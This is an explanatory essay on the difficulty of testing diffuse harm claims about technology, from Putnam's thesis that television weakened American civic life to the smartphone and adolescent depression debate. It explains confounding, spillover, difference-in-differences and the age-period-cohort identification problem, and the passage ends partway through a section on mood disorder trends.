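# Why claims that technology harmed a whole society are hard to test, from television to smartphones and AI

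## What a diffuse harm claim is and what it takes to test one

A diffuse harm claim is a claim that a technology worsens a society gradually and through many channels, with no single event or victim that shows it. After a bridge collapses, investigators can work backwards from the wreckage and casualties. But nobody can identify the evening when television emptied a town's clubs, or prove from one teenager's depression that smartphones made a generation ill. Supporters and skeptics of such claims both have to rely on surveys, hospital records and comparisons between groups. Researchers have spent years testing two of these claims, one about television and civic life in the United States and the other about smartphones, social media and adolescent mental health. Some writers now make a similar claim about artificial intelligence, that people will gradually lose influence over the economy,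 culture and the state as AI replaces them there.

The television claim comes from the American political scientist Robert Putnam. In a mid-1990s essay for the magazine *The American Prospect*, he asked why Americans were joining fewer groups, voting less and trusting one another less than a generation before. He said they were losing social capital, the networks, shared norms and trust that let people act together. After ruling out most of the usual explanations, such as long working hours and the growth of suburbs, he named television as the cause, since it spread just after the most civic generation had grown up. He called this an indictment but did not claim to have proved it. His essay also reported that some observers believed support groups and neighbourhood watch groups were multiplying, and that sceptics suspected distrust led people to watch more television rather than the other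 way round.

The psychologist Jean Twenge made the smartphone claim in a 2017 book, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt brought it to a mass readership in 2024 with *The Anxious Generation*. Haidt argues that anxiety and depression surged among adolescents when their social lives moved onto smartphones and social media. The developmental psychologist Candice Odgers is a vocal critic. According to *Stop blaming the phone*, UC Irvine's account of a talk she gave in 2026, she accepts that sadness, anxiety and suicide risk have risen among American teenagers but denies that social media is a major cause. She puts far more weight on the mental health of the adults who raise them. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski object on statistical grounds. They concluded in 2019 that the link between technology use and wellbeing is "too small to warrant policy change", as quoted in *Social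 media is harming adolescents* (2026) by Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch. The critics think the evidence is too weak to support Haidt's claim, but they do not call social media harmless, as he acknowledges in *Why Some Researchers Think I’m Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*.

### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions. The first is whether the trend is real, such as whether teenagers did become more distressed or Americans less civic. To answer it, researchers need to ask comparable samples the same question year after year, and to know that the way of measuring hasn't changed. If hospitals start to record self-harm under a new code, the count can rise even when the number of patients doesn't. Definitions matter as much. Putnam excluded mailing-list organisations such as the Sierra Club, although they were growing fast,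 because their members never meet. A researcher who counted them would see a smaller decline.

Haidt and Rausch named the other two questions. The product safety question is whether using a technology harms its users. The historical trends question is whether the spread of a technology caused a change in a whole population over years. Haidt and Rausch grant that this question is harder, since surveys and experiments run today cannot by themselves establish what caused a change that began more than a decade ago.

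In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, testified to the US Senate that a National Academies of Sciences report gave no grounds for concluding that social media had changed the mental health of adolescents as a population. Haidt and Rausch object that his statement bears only on the question of historical trends, and that the same report has a long chapter on harm to individuals. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026) describes the two camps as talking past each other on this distinction.

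Even if the answer to the product safety question is yes, the historical trends question remains open. Suppose that over ten years the number of teenagers with depression in a country rises from 100 to 200 per 1,000. If heavy social media use raises a person's risk by three percentage points, and 300 of every 1,000 teenagers become heavy users, heavy use accounts for nine of the 100 additional cases. The product is unsafe, but something else caused nearly all of the rise. If heavy use instead raises the risk by 20 points and 400 become heavy users, it accounts for 80 of the 100. The effect on the national figures depends on the size of the harm and on how many people take up the technology. It also depends on what the technology replaces. If an hour online replaces an hour of drinking, the app may do its users some harm while the national figures improve.

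Haidt and Rausch use the scale of harm to individuals to support a historical claim about the population. They estimate that social media directly harms more than ten million American adolescents a year through compulsive use, lost sleep, sexual harassment or blackmail, and they estimate depression separately. They argue that harm to so many people amounts to a change in the population, which makes the historical claim much more plausible but does not prove it. That seems fair, because a trend is a difference between two dates, and a count of people harmed today does not show how many of them would have been harmed in some other way in 2005.

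According to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), John Stuart Mill distinguished the effects of causes from the causes of effects in 1843, and thought the effects of causes "far more accessible to our study". The social scientist Chris Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, illustrates the difference with heart surgery. Doctors can run a trial to learn how much an operation raises the chance of survival, but nobody can observe whether Alice, who had the operation and lived, would have died without it. The product safety question is like the one the trial answers, and the historical trends question is like the one about Alice. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) argues that the two kinds of question call for different tools, and that reasoning about what would have happened otherwise cannot wholly remove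 the ambiguity in cases like Alice's.

### How researchers measure a link

Two numbers recur throughout these debates. The correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 (one falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (both rise in exact proportion). Its square is the share of variance explained, which is how much of the variation between people on one measure can be predicted from their scores on the other. A correlation of 0.5 explains 25% of the variance. Haidt and Rausch cite a correlation of 0.18 between social media use and anxiety, which explains about 3%. "Explained" is a statistical term here and does not imply causation.

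The share of variance explained describes how people differ from one another at one moment, so it can miss the effect of a technology that changes everybody at once. A figure of around three per cent, the size critics of the smartphone thesis have relied on, therefore doesn't show that the harm is negligible. Suppose every teenager in a country spends exactly four hours a day on a phone and loses five points of wellbeing as a result. Phone use has lowered every score, but it explains none of the differences in wellbeing because nobody differs in use. A small correlation is not evidence of a large hidden effect, either.

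The standardised effect, written d, or g when corrected for small samples, is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. On one common wellbeing questionnaire the average is about 51 and the standard deviation about 7, so an effect of 0.22 is about 1.5 points. Such a shift can matter more at the edge of the distribution than in the middle. If scores follow a bell curve, just under 8% of people score below 41, which some researchers treat as a sign of probable depression. If everyone's score rose by 1.5 points, about 5% would. Haidt and Rausch use this reasoning to estimate that a widespread cut in social media use would lower depression by about a third. The estimate depends on everyone's score rising by the same amount, and the fall in depression would be smaller if people near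 the cutoff gained less than the rest.

### Links without effects

A technology can be correlated with harm even when it has no effect. This can happen through confounding, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose that social media does not affect mood in a town of 1,000 teenagers. Of these, 200 live with a depressed parent, and 40% of that group are depressed themselves, compared with 10% of the other 800. Heavy social media use is also more common among teenagers with a depressed parent (160 of 200) than among the others (240 of 800). A survey would find depression in 22% of heavy users (88 of 400) and 12% of light users (72 of 600), and the whole gap would come from the difference in how many have a depressed parent. Researchers who asked about the parents could remove the gap by comparing teenagers from similar homes, but they cannot make this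 adjustment for a factor they did not measure.

The other way is reverse causation, where the outcome influences the supposed cause. In a second imaginary town of 1,000 teenagers, 100 are depressed. At first, 20 of the depressed teenagers and 180 of the others use social media heavily, a fifth of each group. Then 40 more of the depressed teenagers become heavy users, looking for company or distraction. Now 60 of the 240 heavy users are depressed, or 25%, against 40 of the 760 light users, or about 5%. The total number of depressed teenagers is still 100.

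Odgers thinks something like this does happen, since teenagers are more likely to go online when they are anxious or depressed. Haidt and Rausch reply that heavy use also predicts later depression in studies that follow the same people over time. Both may be right. *The youth mental health crisis*, a review, describes the link over time as probably small and its nature as uncertain, partly because effects run in both directions.

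### Randomised trials and spillover

A randomised trial deals with both problems. Researchers assign people at random to get a treatment or not, so the two groups are alike on average in their parents, their earlier moods and everything else, measured or not. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment caused the difference. A trial is the strongest design for the product safety question, but it fits that question less closely than it seems to. Felton points out that most social media trials ask people to quit for one to three weeks after years of use. The worry about adolescents is that they join young and stay for years, and a habit of comparing oneself with others may outlast a three-week break.

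For the historical trends question there is a deeper obstacle, which is spillover: an effect of one person's use on people who do not use the technology, or use it less. Picture a school of 100 pupils, all on social media. Each pupil's own use adds one point to her distress score, and the other 99 pupils' use adds four more. A researcher who persuades a single pupil to quit will see her score fall by one point. If the whole school quits, every score falls by five. Felton defines the two quantities in this way:

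- the local effect is a person's score if she alone quits, minus her score if nobody quits;
- the global effect is her score if everybody quits, minus her score if nobody quits.

They are equal only if other people's use makes no difference to her. Felton argues that it might, because friends can show her posts on their own phones, low mood can spread from one person to another, and if everyone else has moved online there may be nobody left to meet in person. He compares the lone quitter to someone who gives up smoking in a cramped building full of smokers, though he says he does not mean to equate the harms.

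This answers one argument against Haidt, that small effects in trials prove that the mass adoption of social media was harmless. It is not evidence that the global effect is large. Felton allows that spillover may even reduce harm, because once a technology is everywhere, public pressure may lead companies to remove harmful content or sell tools that limit use. A believer could misuse the spillover argument to explain away any disappointing trial, but the argument can be tested. If scale matters, studies that change the behaviour of whole groups should find larger effects per person than similar studies of individuals.

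Researchers can test a diffuse harm claim with a cluster-randomised trial, in which they randomly assign entire schools or villages to different conditions. Felton expects such trials to be useful for studying widespread access to generative AI as well. They are hard to run because many people who are told to quit a technology keep using it, and because schools influence one another.

### When nearly everyone has the technology

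Random assignment is no help in testing a technology that has already reached almost every home. Television went from about 10% of American households in 1950 to 90% in 1959, which left hardly anyone to compare with the viewers. The few people who go without a technology usually differ from its users in other ways. Suppose that 990 people in an invented sample of 1,000 buy a device that lowers each user's wellbeing by five points, so that their average falls from 70 to 65. The other ten are too poor or too ill to want it, and their average stays at 60. Comparing the two groups would make the device look beneficial. Comparing the users with their own past would show the five-point fall, but a recession in the same years would produce a fall too.

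One way to test such a claim is to study a period when only some people had the technology. A natural experiment uses an accident of timing, place or law in place of random assignment, such as the order in which towns happened to get cable. The accident has to be unrelated to other causes of the outcome. If the cable company served prosperous towns first, their prosperity would confound the comparison.

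Many natural experiments rely on a calculation called difference-in-differences. Researchers compare the change over time in a place that got the technology with the change in a place that had not yet got it. If average distress rises from 10 to 14 in a newly connected town, and from 11 to 13 in a neighbouring town still waiting, the estimated effect is four minus two, or two points. This removes any fixed difference between the towns and any national shock that affected both equally. It rests on the assumption that, without the technology, distress would have risen by the same amount in both towns.

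Natural experiments of this kind help answer the product safety question. Because they cover whole communities, they also capture some of the spillover that trials of individual volunteers miss. This brings them closer to answering the historical trends question, but they don't fully answer it. The comparison ends when the waiting town gets its own cable, so it misses effects that take ten years to appear. It also misses changes that reach both towns together, such as gloomier national news, even if the technology caused them.

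Researchers therefore can't use these designs to determine what share of a national trend one technology caused. Felton knows of no formal method for attributing such a trend to a cause. The informal alternative is to rule out rival explanations one by one, but he sees problems there too. Economic transformations and the adoption of new devices unfold slowly, so nobody can say in advance when their effects should appear, and two causes may each make the other worse. Putnam used this informal method. For each possible cause, he asked whether it was correlated with trust and joining groups, whether the correlation survived checks for confounding, whether the possible cause had changed in the right direction over the period, and whether it might be a result of civic decline. He had once thought that Americans were losing touch with their neighbours because they moved house so often, but he dropped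 the idea when census figures showed that they moved slightly less in the 1990s than in the 1950s.

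## Robert Putnam's argument that television weakened American civic life

In *Bowling Alone* (1995), an article for the *Journal of Democracy*, Robert Putnam presented evidence that Americans were withdrawing from groups and public life. Around that time he thought the growth of two-career families might be the most important single cause. By the end of the year he had dropped that idea and blamed television instead, in a lecture published as *Tuning In, Tuning Out* (1995), with a shorter version in *The American Prospect*. In his 2000 book, also called *Bowling Alone*, he used much larger surveys and attributed the decline to several causes.

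### The evidence of decline

Much of Putnam's early evidence came from membership records. Union membership fell from 32.5% of American workers outside farming in 1953 to 15.8% in 1992. Membership of parent-teacher organisations fell from more than 12 million in 1964 to about 7 million thirty years later. The title "Bowling Alone" refers to a decline in league bowling, which fell by 40% between 1980 and 1993 even though the number of bowlers rose by 10%. Putnam cared about the leagues because team members sit together between turns and talk, sometimes about the local schools.

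Long-term membership records are biased towards showing decline because only old organisations have them. A man who leaves the Elks, a fraternal club, for a new hiking group counts as a loss and never as a gain. The General Social Survey, which puts the same questions to national samples nearly every year, asks about every type of group. According to Putnam, the average number of memberships fell between 1967 and 1993 from 2.8 to 2.0 among college-educated Americans, from 1.8 to 1.2 among high-school graduates, and from 1.4 to 1.1 among people with less schooling.

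These figures compare people with the same amount of schooling, and the decline depends heavily on that comparison. Putnam admitted that without it the trend is "not nearly so clear". Educated people join more groups, and the share of adults with more than 12 years of education rose from 28% to 50% after 1972. Putnam estimated that the extra schooling alone should have raised trust and membership by 15 to 20%. Instead memberships fell by about that much and trust by 20 to 25%, so part of what he set out to explain was the absence of an expected increase.

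Time diaries also showed a decline. In 1965, 1975 and 1985, researchers asked national samples to write down everything they did in a day. Over those twenty years, the time people spent on clubs and organisations fell by roughly half, and informal visiting fell by perhaps a quarter, though the samples were small and not fully comparable. Turnout in national elections dropped by nearly a quarter between the early 1960s and 1990. The share of Americans who had been to a public meeting on town or school affairs in the past year fell from 22% in 1973 to 13% in 1993.

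Critics suggested that Americans might be meeting in new groups, or in bars, which club membership records would miss. Putnam later found two commercial datasets that could test this, and described them in a 1999 lecture at the London School of Economics, published as *Civic Disengagement in Contemporary America*. The polling firm Roper had asked about 1,000 people a month whether they had done any of twelve civic activities in the past year, which gave him 415,000 respondents. The share who had done at least one fell by about a quarter between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. Activities that people can do alone, such as signing a petition, fell by 10 to 15%, while those that need other people fell by 40 to 50%. A marketing survey by the firm DDB covered informal life. The average American went to twelve club meetings in 1975 and five in 1999, and picnics fell from four a year to two.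 Going out to bars and nightclubs dropped by about 30%. These results made it hard to argue that Americans had merely swapped old clubs for new ones.

### Clearing the suspects

Putnam listed eleven possible causes but did not claim to have examined them all. He never got to the spread of chain stores and branch firms, for example. He applied the four tests already described to the causes he did examine, but in practice he relied most on a further question, whether civic life had declined faster among the people most exposed to the suspected cause.

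Long working hours were a poor explanation for the decline, because employed people belonged to somewhat more groups than people without jobs, and workers with longer hours were more active in civic life. Busy people cut back on sleep, reading and television before clubs. The decline was also the same for full-time workers, part-time workers and people outside the workforce. Financial strain did correlate with lower engagement, since poorer people join fewer groups and trust others less. But membership and trust fell at every income level, and slightly more among the affluent. Putnam could not rule out a general sense of insecurity that affected rich and poor alike.

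Putnam had already rejected residential mobility as an explanation for the decline, but the move to the suburbs was another possible explanation. People in the twelve largest metropolitan areas were about 10% less trusting than people in other cities and towns, but the decline was virtually identical in big cities, suburbs, small towns and the countryside.

Putnam had once favoured women's move into paid work as an explanation for the decline in group membership. He found that working women belonged to slightly more groups than housewives, and that the decline was somewhat steeper among housewives. He did not think this ruled the explanation out, because the most energetic volunteers may have been the first to take jobs. That would raise the average among employed women and lower it among housewives even if no woman changed her habits. He also could not explain why, allowing for education,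 memberships were falling faster among women (20 to 25% a decade) than among men (10 to 15%). He concluded that the explanation was "not proven", a term he took from Scottish law.

Putnam found a stronger case for family breakdown, though he counted it as a modest cause. Married people were about a third more trusting than comparable single people and belonged to 15 to 25% more groups, and the unmarried share of adults rose from 28% in 1974 to 48% in 1994. But trust and group membership also fell substantially among the happily married, and some marriages may have failed because one partner was already a distrustful loner.

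Putnam compared states and countries and concluded that the welfare state had not caused the decline in civic life. American states that spent more on welfare had no less trust or group membership than states that spent less, and across 19 rich countries both measures were, if anything, higher where government was larger. He also found evidence against the theory that white Americans had left community groups to avoid desegregation. During the 1980s, black Americans withdrew at least as fast as white Americans, and white segregationists left no faster than more tolerant whites.

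### A break between generations

Age was the exception to this uniformity. Older Americans joined more groups, trusted others more and voted more. Putnam first took this for an age effect, in which people become more involved in civic life as they get older and settle down. Two other explanations were possible. A period effect comes from the year in which people are surveyed and affects everyone alive at the time, as when Americans of all ages lost faith in their government between 1965 and 1975. A cohort effect comes from when people were born and stays with them as they age.

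Putnam used the General Social Survey to follow cohorts through time. People born in 1947, for example, were 25 in its first year, 1972, and 47 in 1994. If joining rose with age, their memberships should have climbed, but across successive cohorts trust and membership fell more often than they rose. He also compared two surveys that had asked an identical question about trust, on average ten years apart. An age effect would have made the same cohorts more trusting in the later survey, but they were 5 to 10% less trusting. Putnam concluded that the differences between old and young came mainly from when they were born, plus a modest period effect in the 1980s. He conceded that this kind of analysis has more unknowns than equations, so his choice between explanations rested partly on judgement.

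Holding education constant, Americans born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 groups each, compared with 1.1 for those born in the late 1960s. Between 50 and 60% of the older cohort said that most people could be trusted, compared with 25% of the younger. About 75% of the older cohort voted, compared with 40 to 45% of the younger. Putnam called the people born roughly between 1910 and 1940 the "long civic generation". Starting with those born in the early 1930s, each cohort was less engaged than the one before.

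Such gaps can lower a national average through generational replacement, as older cohorts die and younger ones take their place. Suppose a country has only two generations, an older one averaging 1.9 memberships and a younger one averaging 1.1. If the older generation shrinks from 62% of adults to 31%, the average falls from about 1.6 to 1.35, a drop of roughly 15%, even though nobody has left a club. These percentages match the long civic generation's share of voters, which fell from 62% in the 1960 presidential election to 31% in 1992.

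This also explained why clubs did not empty sooner if the cause lay in the 1940s and 1950s. The less civic cohorts became a large part of the adult population only after the mid-1960s, and the boom in college education hid the change for a while.

Putnam then also checked whether the timing of each possible cause matched the decline in civic life. Divorce rates fell after 1945 and jumped only in the 1970s, when the children of the 1940s and 1950s had already left home. Most of those children's mothers did not yet work outside the home. The decline affected people who came of age in the placid 1950s, the booming 1960s and the depressed 1970s alike, so neither prosperity nor hardship explained it.

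### The case against television

Television fit the generational pattern, since the long civic generation was the last to grow up before nearly every home had a set. The number of homes with a set understates the change, because viewing per household kept growing and by 1995 was more than 50% above its 1950s level.

Putnam also found that each additional hour of television was associated with fewer group memberships and less trust, even among people of similar education, income, age, race, sex, work status and place of residence. Newspaper reading was associated with more of both. People who read more newspapers and watched less television than average belonged to 76% more organisations than people with the opposite habits. People who do more of one leisure activity usually do more of others. Putnam noted, for example, that keen listeners to classical music are more likely than others to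 attend baseball games. Television, however, seemed to keep people at home.

Putnam's simplest explanation was that television took time away from civic life, since it filled about 40% of the average American's free hours. A before-and-after study of three Canadian towns gave this some support, finding less community activity once television arrived. He also thought heavy viewing probably made people gloomier about strangers, but granted that gloomy people might watch more.

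Putnam used the link between viewing and joining to estimate that the growth of television might directly account for a quarter to a half of the whole decline. An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose average membership falls from 2.0 groups to 1.5, each extra daily hour of viewing goes with 0.15 fewer groups, and viewing has risen by one hour. If the whole link is an effect of television, then television accounts for 0.15 of the lost 0.5, or 30%. If half of the link exists because people who dislike company watch more and join fewer groups, the share drops to 15%. Putnam's controls could remove the influence of income or schooling, but not of a temperament that his surveys did not measure.

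### Objections in 1996

*The American Prospect* printed three responses to the essay, with a reply from Putnam. In one, *What If Civic Life Didn't Die?*, the sociologist Michael Schudson (1996) doubted both the decline in civic life and Putnam's explanation for it. He cited a survey in which 34% of Americans in 1987 were active in an organisation that worked on community problems, up from 31% in 1967. Putnam's measures could also show a loss where there was none, since someone who leaves the YMCA for a commercial gym drops a civic membership without doing anything less civic.

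Schudson also questioned Putnam's starting point. Turnout had been 49% in the presidential elections of 1920 and 1924, lower than the 50.3% of 1988, and people born between 1910 and 1940 were more civic than both their elders and their children. He thought the puzzle was why that generation had been so engaged, and pointed to the Second World War and Franklin Roosevelt. Putnam agreed that the generation was special and that civic life had risen and fallen before, but he did not accept the later level as a healthy norm. His own later figures partly support Schudson. He calculated the percentage of eligible people who belonged to each of a set of long-established organisations, and found that membership by this measure roughly doubled between 1945 and 1960, so comparisons that begin around 1960 begin at a peak.

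Schudson's sharpest objection was that, by Putnam's own dates, the downturn began with people too old to have been shaped by television as small children. It started with those born in the early 1930s, but fewer than half of American households had a television before 1954. By then most people born between 1930 and 1936 had left home, and those born in the next four years were already in high school. They might have watched television as young adults, although Schudson noted that people watched less in those years. If television mainly took up adults' evenings, older viewers should have left their clubs too, but Putnam had found only a modest decline across all ages. Putnam did not answer the point about birth dates in his reply.

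The Harvard political scientist and sociologist Theda Skocpol accepted the break between generations. In *Unravelling from Above* (1996), she objected to the method of comparing individuals one trait at a time, because associations depend on their leaders. When educated women took jobs and moved their loyalties to professional groups, the parent-teacher association may have become less attractive to the housewives who remained. If so, membership would fall among housewives, whose own lives had not changed, and hold up among the women who had taken jobs. Putnam had found roughly that pattern and counted it as evidence against women's employment as a cause. Such an effect is a spillover, in the sense used earlier, and comparing workers with non-workers cannot detect it.

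Skocpol extended the argument to business and professional elites, who had once led local chapters and now sent cheques to lobbying groups in Washington. Political campaigns had moved from local organisations to television advertising and consultants. Television matters in this account as a political tool, regardless of its effect on viewers. She also thought Putnam had dismissed the 1960s too quickly by assuming that an upheaval changes every age group equally. Upheavals may affect young adults most, which would show up as a difference between generations. She said that, given the data, elite withdrawal was just as plausible an explanation as television.

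Putnam regretted that hasty readers thought he blamed television alone. He conceded that researchers should study the leaders and organisations that provide opportunities for civic life, as well as people's willingness to join. But he was sceptical that a loss of leaders explained the decline, because he had met many conscientious local leaders who could not stop their members drifting away. He thought this explanation suited political parties and women's clubs better than bowling leagues, and that someone would still have to explain why the leaders left.

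The political scientist Pippa Norris replied the same year in a scholarly journal article, *Does Television Erode Social Capital?* (Norris, 1996). She accepted that trust had fallen, with the share of Americans who trusted Washington to do what was right dropping from three-quarters in 1954 to a quarter in 1994. But she noted that some alternative forms of political activity may have grown, and that comparative research had found no uniform long-term decline in turnout or political confidence across the advanced democracies, which also had television. This counts against any claim that television by itself weakens a country's political life. It doesn't refute Putnam, because turnout and confidence in government are not the same as joining clubs or trusting neighbours.

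### The shares in the 2000 book

According to the sociologist Paul Starr's review *The Public Vanishes* (2000), Putnam's book attributed about half of the decline to generational replacement, a quarter to television, and the rest to pressures of time and money and the growth of suburbs. In a 1999 lecture, Putnam had attributed half to generational replacement, about a third to television, and about 10% each to changes in work patterns and urban sprawl. Those shares add up to more than 100% because the categories overlap. Part of television's effect works through generational replacement, since younger cohorts watch more.

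Putnam presented the lecture's figures as best estimates. He based the generational half on comparisons of age groups over time. In the Roper surveys, civic activity fell by 44% among people aged 18 to 29 over two decades but by only 11% among those over 60, as one would expect if less civic generations were replacing more civic ones. For the other causes, he relied on links between individuals' circumstances and their civic habits. Every ten extra minutes of commuting, for instance, was associated with about 10% less of almost every kind of social activity. In the new data, the strongest predictor of civic involvement, ahead of education, was whether people agreed that television was their primary form of entertainment. He now blamed entertainment programmes and exempted the news, whose viewers tend to be more civic. He still could not tell from the data whether television made people disengage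 or disengaged people chose television, and thought both probably happened.

Starr found a different fault in how Putnam divided the decline among its causes. Putnam had shown that the declines in voting, membership, trust and churchgoing were "attributable almost entirely to generational succession", while card games and dinners at home had declined mostly because people of all ages gave them up. When he summed up the causes a chapter later, he combined both kinds of decline into a single loss of social capital. Suppose that club meetings and card games fall by the same amount, club meetings entirely through generational replacement and card games entirely because everyone plays less. Generational replacement then explains half of the combined decline, although it explains all of the decline in club meetings and none of the decline in card games.

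The objection especially weakens the claim that television caused a quarter of the decline. Television may well have kept people of every age from playing cards, but most of the civic decline came from less civic generations replacing more civic ones. To have caused that, television would have had to make whole generations less civic for life, which the comparison of viewers with non-viewers was not designed to test. Starr thought television might have shaped the postwar generations this way. He found it just as plausible that they were less civic because they came of age when politics seemed more remote and more tainted than it had during the Depression and the war, and he judged that Putnam's data could not show which explanation was right.

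## Why birth cohorts and dates alone cannot identify a cause

Before researchers can ask what made the postwar generations less civic, they have to know that the difference was between generations and not just between young and old people. Putnam's comparison of birth cohorts could not establish that by itself. Research on adolescent depression uses the same method and has the same problem.

### One set of figures, many explanations

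A person's age is the survey year minus the birth year, so nobody can change one of the three while holding the other two fixed. Write A for age, P for the survey year (the period) and C for the birth year (the cohort), and suppose that trust follows a straight line in each:

y = aA + pP + cC

The slopes a, p and c are the points of trust gained or lost with each extra year of age, each calendar year and each later year of birth. Adding any number k to a and c and subtracting it from p changes the predicted value of y by k(A + C − P). Since A + C always equals P, this change is zero, and the new slopes fit the data exactly as well as the old ones.

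These invented figures give the percentage of each cohort who trust other people:

| Born | 1970 survey | 1990 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 60 (age 40) | 60 (age 60) |
| 1950 | 50 (age 20) | 50 (age 40) |
| 1970 | – | 40 (age 20) |

One explanation is that trust falls by half a point with each later birth year and stays constant through a person's life. The other is that everyone gains half a point of trust with each year of age, the country loses half a point each calendar year, and generations don't differ. Between the two surveys, the 1930 cohort would then gain ten points from ageing and lose ten from the national decline. Both explanations fit all five figures, as does any mixture of them.

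According to *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, observing the whole population would not separate the effects of age, period and cohort, and neither would following several cohorts over time. Fosse and Winship (2019) explain why in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*. Comparing age groups in a single year gives the ageing slope minus the cohort slope. Following one cohort as it gets older gives the ageing slope plus the period slope, so neither comparison isolates the ageing slope.

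### The assumption behind Putnam's conclusion

Putnam compared people of different ages and also followed birth cohorts over time. Older Americans were more trusting than younger ones throughout the period, so the effect of ageing minus the effect of being born later (a − c) was positive. Cohorts did not become more trusting between 1972 and 1994, so the effect of ageing plus the effect of the period (a + p) was zero or slightly negative. Subtracting the first quantity from the second shows, without further assumptions, that p + c was negative, which means that Americans of any given age trusted less in later surveys than people of that age had in earlier ones. But flat lines for each cohort show only that ageing and period effects roughly cancelled out. To read them as generational change, Putnam had to assume that getting older does little to make people more trusting.

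He defended this choice as simpler, because the generational explanation needs one force and the alternative needs two that offset each other for more than twenty years. This is a good argument against the extreme alternative, in which ageing explains the whole gap between generations. On Putnam's figures, trust was roughly 30 points lower among people born in the late 1960s than among those born in the early 1920s, or about two-thirds of a point per birth year. For ageing to explain all of that, people would have to gain more than 30 points of trust between the ages of 20 and 70, while the country lost about 15 points between 1972 and 1994.

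A moderate version is harder to dismiss. If people gain only ten points between 20 and 70, the generational slope shrinks by nearly a third and the period decline grows to match. Putnam had already accepted a modest period effect in the 1980s, so his own explanation was not purely generational. His assumption seems reasonable as an approximation and makes a sizeable generational decline likely, but it is too weak to support a precise breakdown, such as his later estimate that generational replacement accounted for half of the decline.

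### Bends in the line

The number k only tilts a line, so it cannot create or remove a bend. If trust is level across cohorts born between 1900 and 1930 and then falls by half a point per birth year, setting k to 0.5 makes the line rise by half a point per birth year up to 1930 and stay level afterwards. Both slopes change, but the bend stays at 1930 and keeps the same size. Fosse and Winship stress that the straight-line part of each effect is the only part researchers cannot estimate. Researchers can still estimate bends and sudden jumps.

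The turning point that Putnam found among people born around 1930 is therefore more reliable than his claim that each later generation was less civic than the one before. Schudson's objection about birth dates also depends on that turning point.

The date of the bend can still vary with the survey question and the adjustments. Putnam held education constant. Downey's *Trust and Well-Being* looked at whether people think others try to be helpful. The share who think so changed little across cohorts born between 1900 and 1940, then fell by more than 30 percentage points over the next 60 birth years. Demo Memo (2011), a demography blog, found that Americans born between 1941 and 1950 were consistently the most trusting. On these raw percentages, the most trusting cohort partly grew up with television, which was spreading while its members were children or teenagers.

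### What the remedies assume

The intrinsic estimator, one of several methods statisticians have proposed for choosing among the solutions, picks the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. For the three slopes in the invented table, that means setting k to one-sixth. Trust then rises by 0.17 points per year of age, falls by 0.17 per calendar year and falls by 0.33 per birth year. If the true explanation were purely generational, this would understate the generational decline by a third. The real estimator uses separate coefficients for every age group, survey year and cohort, so the answer also depends on how many groups there are. No theory of ageing or of history gives a reason to prefer the smallest coefficients.

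Another method is a hierarchical model, in which researchers fit a line or curve for age and treat the differences between years and between cohorts as random variation around an average. The fitting procedure pulls those differences towards the average, which tends to hide a steady trend or shift it to another part of the model. Fosse and Winship conclude that users of either method are choosing one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally well, often based on untested or untestable assumptions. Masters and Powers (2020), in *Clarifying assumptions in age-period-cohort analyses and validating results*, attribute many of the conflicting conclusions in this literature to unstated assumptions and poor checking.

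Fosse and Winship prefer to state a weaker assumption openly and accept a range of answers. In the invented example, a researcher might assume that ageing never reduces trust and adds at most ten points between the ages of 20 and 70. The ageing slope then lies between 0 and 0.2, and the generational slope must lie between −0.5 and −0.3, so the researcher can conclude that generations account for most of the decline. These bounds are only as good as the outside knowledge behind them, but a critic who thinks ageing matters more can see exactly which number to dispute.

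Researchers can also measure the intermediate steps through which age, period or cohort affects the outcome. Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues point out in *An assessment and extension of the mechanism-based approach* (2017) that this requires a complete set of steps for one of the three. To meet that requirement for age, a researcher studying trust would need to measure every way ageing might change it, including through marriage, home ownership and experiences that no survey records.

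### Conflicting results on trust

Researchers have reached different conclusions about American trust, as one would expect when the data fit more than one explanation. Robinson and Jackson (2001), in *Is Trust in Others Declining in America*, analysed surveys from 1972 to 1998 and found that trust changes with age, though not in a straight line. This is evidence against the simplest form of Putnam's assumption. Yet *Rethinking the Decline in Social Capital* lists their article among studies that found less trusting generations replacing more trusting ones. *Age, Period, and Cohort Effects on Social Capital* (2012) applied the intrinsic estimator to General Social Survey data from 1972 to 2010 and reported a considerable fall in trust across both periods and cohorts.

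Downey's calculation shows how leaving out age can affect the answer. He estimated a cohort effect with the mix of survey years held fixed, and a period effect with the mix of cohorts held fixed, but neither step held age fixed. Any gain in trust from ageing would therefore appear as a rise over time and a fall from earlier to later cohorts. He found a steep fall across cohorts and a small, generally rising period effect. A generational decline alone could produce that result, but so could a smaller decline combined with a gain from ageing.

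In an article published by LSE (2015), a researcher estimated period and cohort effects together and found little evidence of a negative cohort effect on trust after adjusting for education, race, religious tradition and other characteristics. The researcher thought earlier studies disagreed because they had not both made these adjustments and separated period from cohort.

Part of this conflict may be over what counts as a generational effect. Suppose younger people trust less only because fewer of them belong to churches. Comparing older and younger people of the same religious tradition could make the cohort effect vanish, but generational replacement would still lower the national average. Adjusting for religion helps explain why generations differ, but a researcher who wants to know how much replacement lowered trust should not do it.

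### The same problem with mood disorders

Twenge, who had made the case against smartphones in her 2017 book, led Cooper and other colleagues in a cohort analysis of depression and suicidal behaviour. *Age, Period, and Cohort Trends in Mood Disorder and Suicide-Related Outcomes* used National Survey on Drug Use and Health interviews with 212,913 adolescents from 2005 to 2017 and 398,967 adults from 2008 to 2017. One measure was a major depressive episode in the past year, meaning at least five of nine diagnostic symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. The share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had one rose from 8.7% in 2005 to 13.2% in 2017. Among 18- to 25-year-olds the share rose by 63% between 2009 and 2017, while among people aged 26 and over it stayed level or fell slightly.

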